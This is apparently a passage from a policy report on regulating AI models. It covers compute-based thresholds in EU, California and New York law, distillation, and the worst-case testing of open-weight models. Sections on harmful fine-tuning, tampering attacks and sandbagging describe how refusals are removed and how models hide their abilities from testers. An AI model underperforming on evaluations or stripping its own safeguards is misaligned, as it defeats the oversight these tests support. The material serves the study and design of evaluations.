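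The gains apply to particular tests. A calculator makes a model better at arithmetic but not at writing, whereas more training usually improves both. In the survey, training a model to follow instructions has a gain of over 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language tests. The gain is that large mostly because a bigger training run is a very inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions.

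Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have limited confidence in each estimate. Their examples are at least three years old. Many current products already include web search, code execution and step-by-step reasoning, so applying the 2023 factors to them would count part of the gain twice.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Few organisations could afford that, but far more people can pay for improvements made after training. The researchers suggest a safety buffer, in which a developer would introduce protective measures before its model reached a level of capability considered dangerous.

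Users can also combine models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that combining models could enable misuse at much higher rates than using any of them alone, even when each was safe by itself. They concluded that testing models one at a time is inadequate.

### Laws that count training operations

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York classify models by the number of operations used to train them.

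| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Does later training count? | Yes, if the original developer does it; other companies have a separate test | Yes | Yes, under California's definition |
| Does the developer's size matter? | Not for the threshold | Revenue over $500 million brings extra duties | Revenue brings extra duties |

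EU law presumes that a model above its threshold is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office prefers to settle problems through technical discussions and use its formal powers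 only if those fail.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10²⁵ threshold.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total computation counted under the law includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) or other material modification. The revenue test described by PolicyRisk exempts smaller companies from the law's extra duties, however much computation they use. The text of the law in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the leading ones, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then require more legislation.

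New York's law originally covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment also defines a large developer by revenue instead of computation. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

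### A model that two companies train

The EU rules become harder to apply when one company trains a model and another continues the training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will treat such cases. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Take a model with 100 billion weights that its developer, company A, trains on 15 trillion tokens. For many language models, the guidelines estimate training computation as six operations per weight per token, which gives

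6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is 10% below the threshold, so the law does not presume systemic risk. The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose at 10²³ operations. The model is well above that level, so company A has some lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

Company B then trains the model on another 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Company B sells the result under its own name.

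Under the guidelines, company B becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. The threshold here is 3 × 10²⁴, a third of 9 × 10²⁴. Company B used 2 × 10²⁴, so on this test it has none of the duties of a model provider.

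If company A had done the extra training itself, or hired company B to do it, company A would have had to add the two figures and notify the Commission. The guidelines treat everything the original developer does to a model after the start of the main training run, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to other companies. Identical weights could therefore count as a systemic-risk model if company A did or commissioned the extra training, but not if company B did it independently.

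The European Commission had foreseen this and included a second test, for originals below the threshold, in its draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). If company B knew the original figure, or could reasonably be expected to know it, and the sum exceeded 10²⁵, company B would take on the duties for systemic risk. The draft gave a good reason: nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, because it was below the threshold. The final guidelines omit that test.

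Whether company B becomes a provider also depends on whether it knows or can estimate how much computation company A used. If it can do neither, the guidelines replace that figure with 10²³, because the original is not a systemic-risk model. The threshold is then a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², and company B used 60 times as much, so it would become a provider. This could easily happen with an open-weight model, because the number of training tokens may be secret even though anyone can count the weights, and developers of free, open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from giving technical documentation to companies that build on them.

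Suppose instead that company B knows the original figure and uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than a third of the original model's computation, so company B becomes a provider, but the guidelines are less clear about whether its model poses systemic risk. Under their section on modified models, company B takes on the systemic-risk duties only if the original model was already classed as posing systemic risk. Under their annex, however, providers should include the computation used to produce any existing weights they build on, which would bring the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. The annex is closer to the Act, which refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model.

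The original figure is also uncertain. Under the guidelines, a developer may report an estimate it believes is accurate to within 30%, so Company A could report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

According to Orrick, California's law adds together the computation used in the original and later training. If both figures in the example were ten times as large, their total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, would exceed California's threshold, although neither would alone.

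The one-third test is least useful for changes that remove safeguards. Fine-tuning company A's model on a million tokens, far more text than the 51 examples that undid the refusals of Llama-3 models, would take 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Meeting the one-third test would take five million times as many. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as an advantage because most companies that adapt models for their own use avoid the duties of a provider. That is reasonable for a bank that fine-tunes a model on its customer letters, but the amount of computation does not distinguish the bank from someone removing a model's refusals.

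### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Developers can also obtain a capable model with a low count of training operations by distilling a larger model into a smaller one. The EU guidelines tell the smaller model's developer to count the operations used to generate non-public training text, including text the developer later discards, but the developer does not have to count the operations that trained the larger model.

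Suppose a model with 300 billion weights, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, writes one trillion tokens of worked answers. At two operations per weight per token, this takes 6 × 10²³ operations. A developer adds these answers to four trillion tokens of ordinary text and trains a model with 50 billion weights on all five trillion tokens, which takes another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The smaller model's total is 2.1 × 10²⁴, about a fifth of the EU threshold. If learning from the larger model gave it a gain of ten, as in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, it would perform on some tests like a model trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Nobody knows whether this gain would hold at this scale, since the survey's estimate comes from older models.

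If the larger model's owner had published the answers, the smaller model's developer could also leave out the 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission allows this because developers may be unable to tell public text written by a model from other public text.

If the count included all of the larger model's training, a distilled model small enough to run on a phone would be assigned the larger model's 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and its developer would face the systemic-risk duties however little the small model could do. The exclusion is defensible for that reason, but it makes the count a less reliable guide to the capabilities of a distilled model than to those of one trained from scratch.

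Computation at the time of use does not count toward the total. Company A's model, with 100 billion weights, performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A quick answer of 500 tokens takes 10¹⁴ operations, while fifty attempts with 20,000 tokens of reasoning each take 2 × 10¹⁷. A user can therefore spend 2,000 times as much computation on a hard problem and still use only about one 45-millionth of the computation used to train the model.

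A developer can therefore choose between a large model that answers quickly and a smaller one that reasons for longer or makes more attempts. On tasks where extra reasoning or repeated attempts work well, the two may perform equally well, although only the large one exceeds the threshold. The extra work makes each of the smaller model's answers more expensive, which matters to a company serving millions of people but much less to someone who needs a single success.

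### The case for a rough first filter

The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that training computation is an imperfect measure, but uses it because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number. In its consultation draft, the Commission called the measure "currently the best metric for legal certainty" and considered capability tests still too immature for deciding which models are general-purpose.

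An inaccurate measure does less harm when crossing the threshold leads to an evaluation rather than a ban, which is why Heim and Koessler argued for using training computation as a first filter. The EU Act also lets the Commission correct errors in both directions. A developer above the threshold can present evidence that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence, and end if it agrees. The developer cannot leave the class by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, which is sensible given how easily fine-tuning removes refusals.

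The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. This correction is less dependable because somebody has to notice the model first. The developer of a distilled model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations has no duty under the systemic-risk rules to run the evaluations that might reveal its capabilities. Tools, distillation and longer reasoning all make the filter more likely to let a dangerous model through, which is a worse error than stopping a harmless one.

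The threshold also becomes outdated over time. MLex reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Article 51 of the Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

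The EU class is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, so its threshold has to rise as those models use more computation. But better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. A regulator worried about that capability would have to lower the threshold, which would then no longer single out the most advanced models.

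### Whether developers stay below on purpose

A developer could lawfully plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to avoid the EU duties, much as Nvidia designed chips just inside the export limits. There is no published evidence that any developer has done so.

DeepSeek-V3 shows why a low count alone proves little. The guidelines let a developer multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For V3's main training run, that gives

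2,048 chips × 4.67 million seconds × 988 × 10¹² × 0.44 ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁴

That is less than half of the EU threshold, but DeepSeek's limited supply of chips gave it another reason to use less compute. It also released V3 eight months before the EU duties took effect.

Lobbying is not evidence of avoidance either, because a company can ask for a higher training threshold without having reduced its training to fit the present one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, which suggests that the duties are burdensome enough for governments to care about.

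Better evidence would be an internal document that gave the threshold as the reason for a training run's size, or an unusual cluster of models just below 10²⁵ with few just above. A cluster would be hard to detect because, under the 30% margin, a reported figure of 10²⁵ could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵, and developers below the threshold do not have to notify the Commission. The Commission can request their technical documentation, which covers the computation used, but developers of free, open-source models below the threshold are exempt from keeping it.

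## How to test what a product can become

Testers have to fine-tune a model and connect it to tools themselves to find out what it can do after those changes. If buyers will install a chip by the thousand, testers likewise have to install it that way and measure the result.

A test of this kind has six steps:

1. Name the restricted capability as a task that testers can score, and set a limit. "Helps with hacking" is too vague, but "breaks into this simulated company network within two days" is precise enough.
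2. List the routes to the capability, such as unlocking, fine-tuning, tools, repeated attempts and combination with other products.
3. Set attacker budgets in money, skill, data and time.
4. For each budget, build the strongest form of the product that the attacker could reach, and test that form.
5. Add a margin for progress, because attacks get cheaper and better after the test.
6. List the changes that will require a new test.

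In the notation used earlier, a test of the product as sold measures c(x), while step 4 estimates C_b(x) for several values of b.

AI developers are often vague about attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the published safety policies of twelve developers. Magic's policy describes a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies mention "low skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining either term, so two developers may seem to have tested against the same attacker when they have not. Zhang proposes rating attackers on six fixed scales: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time scale from under a day to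 more than six months.

### How the budget decides the result

Suppose a regulator wants to keep an open-weight model from completing more than 50% of the tasks in a test of a restricted skill. Testers measure four forms of this hypothetical model. Each form includes the improvements in the rows above it.

| Form | Money | Skill | Data | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | None | Can type a question | None | Minutes | 20% |
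| With search and code tools | Under $100 | Can install software | Public web pages | A day | 35% |
| After a small modification | $1,000 | Can follow a fine-tuning guide | Public examples | A week | 48% |
| After a large modification | $100,000 | Experienced team | Examples written by experts | Three months | 61% |

Given the same test results, a regulator worried about amateurs with $1,000 would allow this model, but one worried about organised groups with $100,000 would not.

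The budgets in the table are also not fully independent, because if the team with $100,000 publishes its modified copy, the amateur gets the 61% version for free. For an open-weight model, the regulator should therefore test with the budget of the richest group that might publish its work. This does not apply to chips, because each buyer has to pay for its own cluster.

The 48% result is also too close to the limit to be reassuring. If the test has 200 tasks, the margin of error from chance alone is about seven points either way.

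Attacks may also get cheaper after a product is approved. The score rises by 13 points when the attacker's budget rises a hundredfold. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount, 6.5 points, an attacker needs about $2,000 to reach the 50% limit. If the cost of the attack halves every year, an attacker with $1,000 can reach that limit after a year. An approval based on the $1,000 attacker would then be out of date, but people would still have copies of the weights.

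For the last step, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI with the safety organisation Concordia AI, tells developers to retest after a material change in the training data, later training, design, tool use, abilities as an agent or manner of release. Developers make all of these changes themselves, but the restoration gap can also grow while the product stays the same, as it did when McKay published Fortify. The list should therefore also include outside events, such as a much cheaper attack, a better scaffold or the publication of a modified copy.

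### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The last condition is sensible because an attacker who could train such a model would not need gpt-oss.

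The released version of OpenAI's model scored zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. A refusal hides whether a model could have answered, so OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward a copy for complying with unsafe requests. The copy refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. After further training in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20% on the same questions.

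The Safety Gap Toolkit measures the capabilities that remain after safeguards are removed, but OpenAI also tried to add new ones to gpt-oss. For biology, it trained the model to browse the web while reasoning, because browsing had substantially improved results in its earlier work. It used public and internal biology data, and made more by having o3, one of its closed models, insert errors into published laboratory procedures. It then trained gpt-oss to find the errors.

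For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the model a terminal (a program for typing commands to a computer) and trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges. These are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system or decodes a file to find a hidden string. The model could browse the web here too, so OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could infer that it was also below "High".

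The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, often by a small margin. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The model scored below o3 on the challenges, and neither could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public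 source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what the best models could do. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The study is strong evidence about the attacks OpenAI tried, since the company used its best training methods on its own model, but weaker evidence about the most the model could be made to do. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data were limited and its scaffolds simple. It also did not try to put back the hazardous text it had filtered out of the original training data, which an attacker with the right documents could do.

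### Comparing a model with what is already available

OpenAI based its decision partly on marginal risk, the additional risk a release creates given what people can already do. The argument for this standard is that a regulator can affect only that additional risk. If three equally capable models are already on thousands of computers, blocking a fourth barely hinders an attacker and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful product.

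The main objection to limiting only how much each release adds is that small increases add up. Suppose the best public model scores 38% on the invented test, and the regulator allows any release that adds no more than four points. Four releases could then score 42%, 46%, 50% and 54%. Each meets the standard, but the fourth exceeds the 50% limit. OpenAI itself warned about this and recommended considering absolute risk as well.

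The answer also depends on the baseline. OpenAI used o3 without refusals to estimate what attackers could already get from o3 by evading its safeguards or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. But o3 was a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its users. If monitoring stopped some attackers, they could get less from o3 than the comparison assumed, and gpt-oss added more risk than it showed. The open-weight models are a better baseline because nobody can withdraw them. However, OpenAI did not fine-tune them for harm, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. Zhang points out that developers who assume different attackers measure added risk from different baselines, which affects comparisons between them.

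Baselines can also change quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that two open-weight models of 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare, which is a reason not to give them up lightly, though someone in favour of a release could argue that holding it back would gain only a few months.

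An absolute limit is the better test of whether a capability is dangerous, while comparing a product with those already available shows whether withholding it would help. A regulator that uses this comparison to excuse a product that exceeds the limit should compare it only with products that nobody can recall, test them all with the same attacker budget, and fix the baseline at a stated date so that small increases in capability are added up.

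### Forecasting attacks that nobody has tried

Testing modified copies is also useful for models whose weights stay private, because testers can't try every prompt. There are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether modifying a model could show how much of a restricted capability an untried prompt might bring out.

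Researchers made 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods meant to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, and added one that another group had published. They attacked all 65 in eleven ways. Five attacks used only prompts, and six changed the weights or the activity inside the network. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. They then repeated the comparison with a prompt attack from UK AISI that most of them had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

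Modifying the model often raised scores much more than prompt attacks did. One model protected with the unlearning method RMU answered 26% of the hazardous questions correctly. The best prompt attack raised this to 34%, and the best modification raised it to 57%. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps on 128 or fewer examples, so a developer can easily run them.

This works partly because different attacks exploit related weaknesses. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks succeeded. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to test for a safety margin, much as engineers design a building to hold several times its expected load. If the fine-tuned copy stays below the limit, an unknown prompt is less likely to push the original above it.

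The rule has exceptions. On the original Llama model, with no knowledge suppressed, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best modification reached 71%. All 65 models came from the same small model and the test was multiple choice, so the results may not apply to a large model that does long tasks with tools.

### Checking testers with hidden abilities

A model may also score below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, and a careless one might cause it by accident. Researchers check whether testers would recover the hidden ability by building password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret string. The researchers have the password, so they know the model's true score.

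According to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the restricted capability. Reinforcement learning, which only requires judging the model's answers, was less reliable.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, two of which hid abilities. A second team had up to 160 person-hours to identify which ones, without training the models. It found one, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the three that hid nothing. With 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

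Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both models that were hiding abilities. The team still struggled to identify them because the same training sometimes improved models that weren't hiding anything. This hardly matters when testing what a product can become, because testers need the highest score they can get, whether or not the model was hiding abilities.

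The demonstration had to come from the task under test, because training on other tasks did not work. For a dangerous task, testers may therefore need an expert to write out a correct answer, even though nobody wants such an answer stored.

Fine-tuning does not always recover more capability than prompting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on altered versions of the small model Mistral. On one password-locked version, fine-tuning raised accuracy to only about 20%, while five worked examples in the prompt raised it to 51%. On a version protected by circuit breaking, fine-tuning did better, with accuracy of 55% to 58% compared with 27% for the examples.

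*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that small random changes to a locked model's weights improved its score without the password but not with it. In the Mistral comparison, this method recovered little. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that reference-grafting did as well as fine-tuning across eleven locked models. Testers should try several methods and keep the best result for each model.

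A developer can use the same idea to check its own testers. Suppose it password-locks a copy of its model, lowering the copy's score from 60% to 25%, and testers without the password raise the score to 53%. They recovered 28 of the 35 hidden points, or 80%. If they had recovered only 20% of those points, a low score from them on the real model would be little evidence that it lacks the capability. A high recovery rate is less conclusive, because a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model adopts for reasons of its own, as Taylor and colleagues warn.

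### What institutes and developers tested in 2026

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Government institutes tested several open-weight models in 2026, but mostly as released. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the external safeguards of the closed models it used for comparison. It did not test any model with its safety training removed, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could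 misuse GLM-5.2.

That omission matters more in some subjects than in others. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks on developing software exploits, so removing its refusals would have added little there. It did refuse some sensitive biology questions. CAISI's biology test measured how willingly and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether its answers were correct.

UK AISI likewise made no special effort to improve the open-weight models in its cyber comparison, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. It has written elsewhere that auditors cannot assess the risks of a modified model by testing only inputs and outputs, and that full access gives more rigorous estimates of the worst case.

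The two institutes also tested one model before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had put online on 16 July and planned to release as open weights by 27 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only a selection of tests. They published their findings on 23 July, four days before the planned release, which left little time to act on a bad result.

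Developers may do more testing in future. The *Framework* describes worst-case tests with harmful fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release leaves time for a worst-case test but doesn't ensure that anyone runs one.

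Other organisations have begun to test modified models already in circulation. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US Military Academy, describes a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism that included open-weight models modified to remove their refusals. These models had almost no safeguards left.

### Measuring a cluster of chips

The same steps work for chips, if the testers measure a cluster on a real job. Suppose a regulator wants to prevent buyers with up to $40 million from training a model of a certain quality in less than 60 days. A new chip costs $20,000, including its share of the network, so that budget buys 2,000 chips. The invented results are:

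| Chips | Cost | Software | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 million | Standard | 110 days |
| 1,000 | $20 million | Tuned for this chip | 70 days |
| 2,000 | $40 million | Tuned for this chip | 38 days |

The chip passes when tested in a $20 million cluster but fails in a $40 million one. A regulator who tested only the smaller cluster with standard software would have thought the job took nearly three times as long as necessary.

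The test job should specify how good the finished model must be and leave its design open. DeepSeek got good results from H800s partly by designing V3 around the slow links between them, and a test that required a fixed design would have missed this. The regulator needs a second job to measure text generation, since a chip like the H20 is much better at that than at training.

Testers can estimate how long the full 38-day job would take by timing a few hundred steps and multiplying, because training repeats the same kind of step many thousands of times. At $2 per chip-hour, a one-day test on 2,000 chips costs $96,000. Testers would have to allow for breakdowns, which a one-day test mostly misses. They should also be careful about applying the result to a much larger cluster, where communication between chips may take up more of the time.

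Skill belongs in the budget here too, but once somebody publishes the tuned software, as DeepSeek did, every buyer can reach the faster figure.

### Confirming that the tested version is the one in use

These tests are useless if the developer submits one product and supplies another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. With open weights, this is easy to check. Testers can publish a cryptographic hash of the file they tested, which is a short code calculated from the file, and anyone who downloads the model can compare it with the hash of their own copy. If even one weight changes, the hash changes too, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

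CAISI avoided the problem by downloading GLM-5.2 from the public site and running it on its own servers. Two versions were available, which stored the weights with different precision, and CAISI chose the one that Z.AI appeared to use for Z.AI's customers. It also reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly.

OpenAI's study tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI describes as similar in capability to the final one. This is reasonable before a release, but it shows how easily a small mismatch between the tested and released versions can arise without any dishonesty. Briefly repeating the tests on the final version would resolve it.

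When a company keeps the weights private, customers cannot calculate their hash. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that could let a company show that a fixed private model achieved a stated result without revealing the model. The company would still have to prove that it uses the same model to answer its customers. More simply, testers can open ordinary accounts and repeat part of the test without warning. The road measurements in the Volkswagen case were a similar check. For chips, testers can buy samples from a dealer instead of accepting them from the manufacturer.

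A matching hash proves only that the file is the same. A password-locked model has the same hash in the laboratory and in use, so testers also need the checks for hidden abilities.

A hash can't identify modified copies of a model, because any fine-tuning changes it. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models were trained independently, which could help trace a dangerous copy back to its original.

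### Lower bounds, cost and unlimited effort

Critics can object that such tests give only a lower bound on the capability an attacker could get from a product, because someone may always find a better attack. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The *Framework* describes simulated tampering as giving upper bounds, which is too optimistic because nobody has tried every kind of tampering.

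A lower bound can still show that a product fails. If a $1,000 modification takes a product over the limit, no later discovery will bring it back under. A pass is less certain, but testers can make it more trustworthy by spending much more than the attacker they have in mind. In the invented example, a regulator worried about attackers with $10,000 should still look at the $100,000 result.

Cost is a more practical objection. Casper and colleagues point out that a full search is infeasible because even one kind of fine-tuning has many settings. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, took 360 runs per model. A test that used $1 million of computing would have added about 18% to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek spent on the final training of V3, but only 2% to the estimated $50 million for GPT-4. A fixed requirement would therefore raise costs by the largest percentage for developers who spend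 the least on training.

Testers can save money by starting with the cheapest attacks and stopping as soon as the product goes over the limit. Some cheap attacks are very informative, such as the 16 steps of fine-tuning that Che and colleagues used. Running the modified model can also be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2. Only products that stay under the limit at every cheaper stage need the expensive test. For an open-weight release, a mistake about one of these products would be permanent.

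Almost any product can be made dangerous with enough effort, so almost every product would fail a test with a large budget if the tester looked only at the final score. A tester can avoid this by comparing that score with what the same attacker could achieve without the product. Suppose an attacker with $100,000 could modify an older public model to score 58% on the invented test. The new model's 61% adds only three points for that attacker. If an attacker with $1,000 could get just 30% from the older model, the new model's 48% adds 18 points. The new model helps the poorer attacker far more, even though only the richer one exceeds the limit.

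## How to write rules that survive redesign

A regulator can set a numerical limit, such as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or a standard based on the rule's purpose, such as "no chip that trains a leading AI model nearly as fast as the restricted ones". The numerical limit is easier for officials to apply, but it is also easier for makers to design around.

### Certainty against adaptability

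The case for a numerical limit runs like this:

1. A maker needs to know whether it may sell a product before it spends years designing it.
2. A number tells the maker this, and a purpose does not.
3. Officials can check a number quickly and cheaply, and two officials will usually agree.
4. If makers find a way around the number, the regulator can change it.

Therefore the regulator should use a number.

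The need for certainty and the saving in enforcement are both real. Premise 2 is only partly true, because rules with numbers often also contain vaguer terms, such as "designed or marketed" for data centres in the 2023 chip rule. Premise 4 is true but leaves out the delay. The US government took a year to restrict the A800 and H800, and another 18 months to restrict the H20.

The case for a purpose standard starts from that delay:

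1. No regulator can foresee every design that would provide the restricted capability.
2. Makers look for the designs whose capability a number most understates.
3. Products sold before the regulator reacts usually stay in use.
4. A purpose standard covers such designs from the first day.

Therefore the regulator should use a purpose standard.

The history of export-limited chips supports the first three premises. The last is weaker, because a standard covers a design in practice only if somebody notices the design, measures what it can do and wins the argument with its maker. Measuring it takes a cluster test, which costs far more than reading a data sheet.

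The choice between a numerical limit and a purpose standard depends partly on how many products it will cover. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are the better choice for conduct that happens often. Suppose a good numerical limit costs $10 million to develop and $1,000 to apply to each product, while a purpose standard costs $1 million to develop and $500,000 to apply. The standard is cheaper for up to 18 products. Nvidia has designed only a handful of data-centre chips for China since 2022, so a government could afford to examine each one, but it could not do this for fine-tuned models, which people publish by the thousand.

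### Anti-avoidance rules in tax law

Courts have applied purpose standards in tax cases for decades. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that follows the wording of the tax code but defeats its purpose. Under Canada's version, a court asks whether the arrangement produced a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer had a genuine main reason for it other than that benefit, and whether it abused the provisions it relied on.

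*Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2023, closely resembles threshold design. Canadian law restricts a company's use of old losses to reduce its tax after somebody acquires control of it, which normally means more than half the votes. A company with about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions made a deal that let an investor, Matco, obtain 35% of the voting shares and all of the non-voting ones. A contract gave Matco much of a majority owner's influence, but it never acquired legal control. The company then started an investment business and used the deductions against the new business's income.

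The Supreme Court disallowed the deductions. It held that Parliament wanted to stop unrelated investors from taking over a company for its losses, and that Matco had obtained the equivalent of control without meeting the test for it.

The main difficulty is that people can disagree about a law's purpose. The trial judge found no abuse, one Supreme Court judge dissented, and the final decision came 15 years after the deal. Parliament chose legal control as the test but used broader tests elsewhere in the same statute, so the company could argue that the narrow test was deliberate. A chip maker could make the same argument about a limit that a government chose as a compromise with trade.

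Britain tries to reduce this uncertainty by requiring its tax authority to first obtain an opinion from an independent panel, and to show that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. This protects ordinary tax planning, but it also lets through arrangements that reasonable people would defend.

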